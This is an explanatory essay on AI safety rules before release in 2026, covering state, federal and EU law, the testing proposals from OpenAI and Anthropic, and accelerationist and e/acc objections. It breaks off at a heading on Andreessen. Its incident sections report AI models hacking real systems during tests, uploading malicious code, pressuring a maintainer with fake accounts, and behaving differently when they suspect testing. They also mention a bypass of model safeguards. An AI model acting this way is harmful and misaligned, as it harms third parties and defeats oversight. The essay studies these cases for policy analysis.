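# Accelerationist and innovation-first objections to AI safety rules before release, and the Silicon Valley advisers who hold them

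## What are rules before release, and what does the law require now?

A rule before release, or pre-deployment rule, is a legal duty that a developer of artificial intelligence must meet before making a model available to others. The duty can range from posting a safety plan on a website to waiting for a government licence. Legislators in Washington, Brussels and several American states have argued for years over how strict the rules should be for the most capable models, which come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many investors and founders in Silicon Valley, including some who have advised the White House, oppose the stricter rules. They argue that compulsory tests and licences would delay the benefits of AI, shield large companies from smaller competitors, let the industry write its own rules and help China catch up.

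Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good in itself or the best route to good outcomes. People with an innovation-first view want the law to allow new technology by default and restrict it only after someone has shown harm. People with a safety-first view think developers of the most capable models should show that the models are acceptably safe before releasing them. Many people combine these views. For example, someone can want AI in hospitals as soon as possible, distrust a licensing office, and still think companies should have to report serious accidents.

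### Training and release

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training the model. A program repeatedly runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Further rounds of training shape how the model behaves with users.

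Most of the leading American developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can alter or withdraw a model after release. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, change and run. Nobody can recall those copies, so a check can keep a dangerous capability out of circulation only if it happens before release.

Release also happens in stages. A company may use a model internally for months, then give access to outside testers, then to a few customers, then to everyone. Under California's frontier AI statute, SB 53 (reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53*, 2025), a model is deployed once a third party can use, modify or copy it. Access given mainly for evaluation does not count, nor does the company's own use. A duty that starts at deployment therefore does not apply to internal use unless the law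 covers it separately.

### From safety plans to licences

The possible rules run from light to heavy roughly as follows.

| Rule | Who acts | When | Can the government block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | The developer writes and posts it | Before or at release | No |
| Notifying the government | The developer tells an agency about the model | During development or before release | No |
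| Voluntary review | A government body tests a model that the developer chooses to submit | Before release | No, though the developer may decide to wait |
| Mandatory testing | The developer, an outside tester or an agency checks for specified dangers | Before release | Only if the law adds that power |
| Licensing | An authority grants or refuses permission | Before release, sometimes before training | Yes |

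Real laws combine these approaches. A safety plan is a stronger requirement if the law makes the company follow it. China requires developers of public chatbots to file with regulators before launch, which in practice falls between notification and licensing. Britain relies on voluntary review by its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release by agreement with the developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

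Mandatory testing with a power to block can look much like licensing, but it lets the developer release a model unless the government objects, while licensing makes the developer wait for approval. An agency with too few staff can therefore delay a model's release under licensing without finding anything wrong with it. Much of the argument about delay depends on which of these a proposal contains.

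### Why laws count computation

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as new ones are released, and companies need to know whether a law applies to them, so legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training. A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training took more than a set number of FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications.

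A common rule of thumb for a standard language model is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of a word in the training data. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of data. Its training needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) operations, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. The developer picks both quantities before the run begins and can work out in advance which rules it will face.

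Each increase of 1 in the exponent means ten times as much computation. The table shows how long a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s would need for each amount at full speed. The H100 is a widely used AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second.

| Training compute | Time on 10,000 chips | Legal line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | About 3 hours | EU: general-purpose model |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 12 days | EU: presumption of systemic risk |
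| 10^26 FLOP | About 4 months | California and New York: frontier model |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 3 years | None in these laws |

Real runs take perhaps two or three times as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Developers shorten them by using far more chips. With 100,000 chips, the ideal time for 10^27 operations falls to four months. The EU's threshold is far enough below California's that a model can be subject to the EU's strictest duties but not to SB 53.

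Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on training computation meets these criteria fairly well, but it measures danger less well. Better methods let later developers reach the same ability with less computation, and California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risk too. Further training through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model may exceed it some time after its first training run.

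The alternative is to set the threshold by what a model can do. The federal government has chosen this approach for its voluntary review, with a classified test of hacking ability. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but a developer cannot be sure of the result until the model exists, and outsiders cannot check a classified test.

### What binds developers in December 2026

No federal statute requires developers to test a frontier model before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026, after new models had shown unusual skill at hacking. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners",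 whom the developer and officials select together. General release can come later, and the order does not specify how long after. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Officials finished the detailed framework in August. The companies at a White House meeting that month, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers. Under an older voluntary scheme that is still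 running, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, has agreements with major developers to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

There is disagreement about how voluntary the federal review is in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of a statute. It calls for Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to the courts. *What Should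 Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group much friendlier to the industry, also describes a de facto licensing regime and complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". The review is voluntary on paper, but export controls are binding law, and a company that has seen the government use them on a competitor has reason to treat a request as more than optional.

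The binding American duties come from state laws and concern disclosure. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It puts heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

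Every frontier developer must publish a short report on a new model before or at release, covering matters such as its intended uses. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. With each new frontier model, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to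 which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which partly closes the gap left by the definition of deployment.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but no one can use the law to block a model's release. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. In AGORA's copy of the law, the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue below the threshold has reporting duties but faces no civil fine for neglecting them.

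Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, which the New York State Senate published as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds and most of its definitions. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines on large developers rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The requirement resembles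 a licence in form, but filing involves no judgement about whether a model is safe.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest of the laws in force. Its duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives the Commission's indicative threshold for such a model as 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risk". Their providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, evaluate it, and assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)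 includes chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among those risks.

This comes close to mandatory testing, but the provider does the testing and does not have to wait for approval. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Officials say they will try talking with companies first. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment software, to December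 2027 or later, but it did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

Congress may go further than any of these laws. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, takes these terms from a Reuters report whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not yet published a text and still disagreed about who would test the models.

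## What is the case for mandatory testing and licensing?

The argument for mandatory testing and licensing begins with who bears the harm. A company that releases a model collects the revenue, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease carried out with its help are mostly people who never bought anything from the company. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. Suppose a release carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected cost to society is $5 billion. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is no more than $500 million, even if every victim sues and wins. If the release earns the company $1 billion, the company can expect to profit from it even though everyone else may be worse off.

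The benefits of a model also reach people who never paid for it, so this reasoning alone could justify subsidies for AI as easily as restrictions. Safety-first writers add that some harm is permanent. Societies learned to build safer cars largely by studying crashes. The innovation-first preference for acting after someone has shown harm relies on the same kind of learning, which works when people can recover from the mistakes. They may not be able to recover from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that its developers can no longer control. A mistaken delay also does harm, and people may die because of it, but a government can lift the delay once it sees the mistake.

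Outsiders are badly placed to judge the danger because the developer holds the training records and internal test results, and knows how often its safeguards fail. Governments have dealt with similar gaps in knowledge by testing aircraft and medicines before the public uses them. With AI, the developer may not know enough either. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the case, warned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to tools. The white paper, whose 24 authors included some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, also said that determined users would get round most safeguards, and that abilities would spread as developers published weights, thieves stole them and competitors reproduced the work.

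Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought governments would have to intervene. They wanted safety standards, some means of enforcement, and registration and reporting duties that would let regulators see what companies were building. The enforcement options they discussed included licensing and a supervisory authority that could penalise violations. Their proposed standards included a risk assessment before deployment, outside scrutiny, and monitoring after release.

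Their worry about the spread of abilities is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. People with modest equipment can retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, so a useful test has to measure what the model could do after a hostile user has modified it.

One argument for a law is that developers may struggle to slow down by themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks competition makes this difficult, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he warned that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make the risks more acute. A company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, and a law that applies to both would remove this disadvantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the race but points out that Anthropic is winning it. He doubts that the industry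 should police itself, which is an argument for public rules over company promises.

These premises support different rules. The public's lack of knowledge is a reason for testing and disclosure, neither of which requires a government veto. The case for a veto rests mainly on the permanence of harm and the pressure of competition. Publishing a bad test result after the harm has happened does little good if the harm is permanent, and a company may release a model despite a bad result if caution would put it at a disadvantage to competitors.

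### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Congress for mandatory testing in June 2026, but they disagreed about what should follow a bad result.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require developers to submit the most capable models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, for evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, then publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had the expertise and capacity for these evaluations.

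The plan also includes yearly outside audits of large developers and security rules for unreleased model weights. CAISI-certified organisations would carry out periodic assessments not tied to a release. Their first priorities would include models that companies use internally and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of the next AI. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

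The deadline addresses the worry about delays at an understaffed agency, but it also means that a Congress hostile to testing could make the duty meaningless by underfunding CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the plan specifies the override of state law far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the plan depends.

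Amodei's first proposal, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, came eight days after OpenAI's and followed the example of aviation. An independent tester would check every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four areas and protect it against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

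He wrote that he had not asked for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law, he argued, might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws. He concedes a good deal to the innovation-first side here, and his case for binding rules depends on the claim that the evidence has since changed.

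Anthropic's accompanying framework sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's (Quartz, 2026). Its effect on smaller developers is disputed separately. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that developers could not choose the most lenient one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time.

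On November 30 Amodei extended his proposals from release to the development of models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposed stopping AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He wanted to slow it down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five elements of the law he has in mind, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

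- Developers would assess the risks whenever a frontier model began training or internal use, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government body or licensed private testers would test and audit the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
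- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Above certain levels of capability, the law would block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is the newest idea. If each generation of AI halved the time needed to build the next, from six months to three, then to six weeks, and so on, the intervals would never add up to more than twelve months. In this idealised case, an unlimited number of generations would fit into a year. A 90-day wait would let new models start contributing to their successors only about four times a year. The company could keep using its older models during the wait, so research would slow but not stop.

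Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version of this. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable, although safety work can go ahead during that time. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers it uses to detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January.

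Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". According to Parekh, Amodei reasons that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic imposed 14 days on itself but wants 60 to 90 days for everyone, as the competition argument would predict. However, investors did not punish this much caution, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might have reacted differently to a six-month delay.

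Reactions outside the company were cool. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, written for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception". Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and its risks, criticised the plan from the other direction. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He agreed with Amodei that federal law should mostly leave states free to go further, and that liability should continue alongside regulation because neither is enough alone.

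Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill for mandatory testing, the American AI Security Act, on September 18, 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency full access to the most powerful models before release. The agency would evaluate how useful the models would be for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency already decides which models fall under the president's voluntary scheme, so the bill would make an existing relationship compulsory and extend it beyond hacking.

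### Which proposals amount to a licence?

Several of these plans use the word "licensed" or include a power to block, but not all of them would require a developer to wait for permission.

| Proposal | Check before release | Power to stop a release | Licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Evaluation by CAISI | None | No |
| American AI Security Act | Evaluation by the NSA | None in Mills' account | Not as Mills describes it |
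| Anthropic's June framework | Independent tests for four dangers | The government can block or reverse it | Close to one |
| Amodei's November plan | Tests, audits and capability thresholds | The government or licensed testers can block release and training | In substance, above the thresholds |

The June framework would amount to a full licence if developers had to wait for approval, and to something lighter if they could release a model after testing unless the government objected. The capability thresholds in the November plan would be a stricter licence, because they cover training as well as release. A developer whose model was above a certain level could not proceed until somebody decided that the model's safety had caught up.

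The American AI Security Act could also come to work like a licence, because a developer that had to wait for the NSA to finish, with no deadline, would effectively need its consent. The Senate draft that Stan describes gives the government a veto that can be challenged in court, which is close to Anthropic's June position.

*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would license auditors to review whether a very large developer's safety framework and practices are adequate. In May, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that the government screen models before release and withhold federal contracts from companies whose models failed. A company that did not need federal business could still release a model that failed the screening.

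Amodei has since argued against giving an agency unlimited discretion to block models, in an early December post on X that 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reproduces in Chinese translation. He said he had observed that agencies with that much freedom often become lax, while those that must justify their decisions, for example to a court, are stricter in practice. He acknowledged that this could look like a defence of Anthropic's interests. He also admitted mistakes in some leaked draft legislation from Anthropic, including an overly broad provision overriding state laws.

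### What the incidents of 2026 show

Amodei's main evidence that the risks have arrived is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional skill at hacking. He treats it as proof that AI models are now strategically important tools. In Congress, Trahan gave the announcement of the model's cyber abilities as her reason for backing a federal bill with Obernolte, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

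Mythos is good evidence that dangerous abilities can emerge from general progress and that testers can detect at least some of them. It is weaker evidence that testing should be mandatory, because Anthropic disclosed the abilities when no federal law required it to test for them. Supporters of a mandate have to argue that another company, under more pressure or with less interest in safety, would have disclosed less.

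The later trouble with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models is more directly about safeguards. According to Mills, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on them after learning of a reported way to bypass the models' protections, which could have exposed their full hacking abilities. The models were already available to users. A mandatory evaluation of safeguards might have found the weakness before release, though it might also have missed the problem, as Anthropic's own checks apparently did.

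Other incidents happened during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions by their models during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

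Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar accident in July. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. The institute says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

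A rule that applies only at release would not have stopped any of these intrusions, which happened during tests. Testers had the models, and they need access before release for the rule to work. In the British case, according to Mills, Mythos 5 had already gone to roughly 100 trusted companies and agencies in June. A mandate would also mean more such tests, often with safeguards off, and so more chances for accidents unless it set strict standards for isolating the systems.

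The incidents make a better case for rules on testing and internal use, such as the risk assessments during development and the evaluators inside companies that Amodei proposes. They also show why people run these tests. Researchers learned, without serious damage, that a widely trusted model would attack a stranger's project under certain conditions.

Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that a July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI startup Hugging Face. The bill would also require developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).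 This would limit the damage from a model that passed its tests and then misbehaved, if the developer still controlled every copy.

### How reliable are the tests?

Critics of mandatory testing can accept most of the safety-first argument and still object that nobody knows how to do the tests well enough. The Institute for Security and Technology, which does not oppose regulation, says most of what OpenAI's scheme needs "has yet to be built". OpenAI writes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, one of the main things it wants CAISI to assess.

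A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. A working attack proves that the model can write one, but a model that fails the test might still succeed with a better prompt, extra tools or further training.

Rare misbehaviour raises a statistical problem as well. Suppose testers run a model *n* times and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives

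*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

so 3,000 clean runs can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.1 per cent. A model that handles 10 million requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day, a rate of 0.01 per cent, and still have about a 74 per cent chance of passing. Even this calculation assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

The second assumption is doubtful, because models can often tell when they are in a test. In the British institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but also said more often that they were being tested. They may have improved, or they may behave better when they suspect a test, and the number of attacks doesn't show which. The opposite happened in Anthropic's incidents, where models did damage because they treated real systems as part of an exercise. In either case, a regulator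 that relied on a model's conduct in simulations could be wrong.

Supporters of testing reply that no serious safety regime depends on a single test. Crash tests keep some bad designs off the road even though they do not prove that a car is safe. Anderljung and colleagues included monitoring after release in their standards because they expected tests to miss things. Evaluators with an employee's access could read training records and internal reports, and study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. OpenAI's plan delays the mandate until CAISI is competent to carry it out, which answers part of the objection but leaves the current generation of models to voluntary review.

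These replies make a good case for testing as a source of information. If CAISI reports that a model can help plan an attack, the developer can strengthen its safeguards and likely targets can prepare, even though the report will miss other dangers. The replies make a weaker case for licensing, because an official has to turn an uncertain result into a yes or a no. An official who decides wrongly either gives a dangerous model the government's endorsement or keeps a useful one from the public. Requiring agencies to justify their decisions, as Amodei prefers, would discipline the process, but the government would then find it hardest to defend a block in court when it rests on the dangers that testers are worst at measuring. Those dangers probably include loss of control, which worries many safety-first writers most.

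## Where does the accelerationist case come from, and what does it claim?

Many opponents of mandatory testing would still object if the tests were perfectly reliable. Some think inventors should not have to prove anything to an official before releasing a product. Others think faster progress does so much good that slowing it is the greater danger. Still others don't believe AI could cause a catastrophe. These views come from libertarian policy research, an unusual strand of 1990s philosophy, venture capital and computer science. People who hold one of them often reject the others.

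### Permission and precaution

Adam Thierer, then a policy analyst at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, set out the best-known version of the innovation-first view in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Permissionless innovation is the principle that people may try out new technologies and business models by default. The government steps in beforehand only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Otherwise it deals with problems as they appear. Thierer contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which he defined as blocking an innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm.

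Thierer's favourite example was the internet. In the 1990s American companies could launch online services without asking permission, and Congress protected them from most liability for what their users posted. He credits this policy for much of America's lead in the industry, though the country also had a huge domestic market and plenty of venture capital.

Thierer's deeper argument is about learning, and he took much of it from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argued that societies become safer through trial and error, so requiring proof of safety before any trial prevents people from learning how to make later products safer. Politics makes this worse because the victims of a bad product can complain to their representatives, but nobody knows who would have benefited from a product that never appeared.

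The precautionary principle also has milder versions. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This lets governments act under uncertainty without requiring proof that anything is harmless. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version defeats itself, because a ban also creates risks and the principle would therefore forbid it, but this objection has little force against the Rio version.

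Most of the testing proposals of 2026 are closer to the Rio Declaration than to the principle Thierer attacks. Anthropic's June framework, for example, would let the government block a model only if it judged the risk unacceptable. Thierer's own rule makes an exception for serious harm, and someone who accepts the rule could still think that a model with exceptional hacking skills qualifies. The remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, so if the whole burden falls on outsiders, they may be unable to meet it even when the danger is real.

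Thierer has since moved to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would stop states from passing their own AI rules, and he argued for it before a House subcommittee in May 2025.

### From Nick Land to e/acc

Accelerationism began as a philosophical view of capitalism and technology, not a position on regulation. Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described the two as a single self-reinforcing process that was escaping human control. He did not expect humans to end up in charge, and he wrote about that prospect with relish. Some left-wing writers later adopted the word for the hope that technology could move society beyond capitalism.

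Guillaume Verdon turned the idea into an internet movement. A physicist, he worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which develops AI hardware, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety. Forbes revealed Verdon's identity in 2023.

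Verdon and a co-author, both using pseudonyms, published the theory that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", which studies how matter that receives energy from outside, such as sunlight, can rearrange itself into structures that absorb the energy and give it off as heat. They draw a much larger conclusion, that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and converts it into entropy (roughly, a measure of disorder).

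According to effective accelerationism (e/acc), life spread because it is good at capturing and using energy, and intelligence helps living things find more of it. In this view, companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to those most useful to civilisation. E/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" and speed this process up. Jezos and bayeslord have no particular allegiance to biological life. They expect intelligence to move into non-biological materials to spread beyond the solar system, and some people in the movement call themselves post-humanists.

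### Why entropy does not create a duty

Even if the physics is right and the universe does favour civilisations that use more energy, a person still needs a reason to want such a civilisation. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that statements about what *is* the case don't imply anything about what people *ought* to do unless one of them already contains a value. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of infant death. It was a regular part of nature for most of history, and people were right to fight it.

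The essay adds that a physical law would not need supporters, since people cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose to slow AI down, the thermodynamic tendency is too weak to stop them. E/acc therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that more intelligence in the universe is good whoever or whatever has it. Someone might defend that premise, but entropy is not evidence for it.

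Verdon's critics have sometimes pushed this objection too far. In a debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, Verdon said that people like friendship because evolution built the preference into them, and Leahy accused him of mixing "is" and "ought". *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, another LessWrong post, calls the accusation unfair, and it was, because explaining where a value came from is different from deriving a duty. But the founding notes include an appeal to help the process along as well as an explanation of it. Some defenders answer that cultures which value growth will outlast the rest. That may be a good prediction about which values will be common, but it doesn't show that those values are good.

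The physics is shakier than the notes suggest, too. England's main result compares how likely a system is to move from a starting state A to either of two end states, B or C. In words, it has the form

ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = equilibrium + reversal + dissipation + spread,

where each term on the right measures a difference between B and C. The result favours the end state that is closer to thermal equilibrium, easier to reverse, gives off more energy on average and does so more consistently across the possible routes to it. Only the dissipation term supports e/acc's story, and the others can outweigh it.

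*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* applies the theory to a tree sealed off with its soil, so that only radiation gets in or out. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it hits a leaf or bare ground, so the tree adds almost nothing to the entropy produced, and eventually it dies and rots. Mercury receives about as much solar energy in total as Earth and is lifeless. The differences come from chemistry and temperature, which the theory cannot provide. The universe as a whole has no outside source of energy, so it doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. England himself was careful, and a commenter on the essay quotes him as writing in 2015 that dissipative adaptation should seem "too simple an idea to be true", because the reality is more complicated.

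The notes also contain a better argument, which does not depend on entropy. It uses the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Suppose half the members of a population have 1.5 offspring each, half have 0.5, and offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly. The average is 1. In the next generation the fitter type makes up three quarters of the population, and the average rises to 1.25. If everyone had started at 1, the average would have stayed there. Jezos and bayeslord infer that a society should protect variety. They argue that officials who regulate from the top use crude models of a complex economy and rely on information that gets worse as it travels up to them, and that a single mistake or corrupt official at the top affects everyone below.

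This is a serious objection to a single licensing office, whose errors would apply to every developer at once. It is a weaker objection to publishing test results, which gives more people information to act on. The argument also leaves out the harm that failures can do to outsiders. In the calculation, the average rose only because the less fit type shrank from half the population to a quarter. That is tolerable when the failures are start-ups that run out of money, but an engineered pandemic would spread beyond the company whose model had helped to cause it.

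E/acc also has critics among readers of the older accelerationist philosophy. Xenogothic, a blogger who has long written about accelerationism, dismisses it in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as "a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism".

### Marc Andreessen's essays

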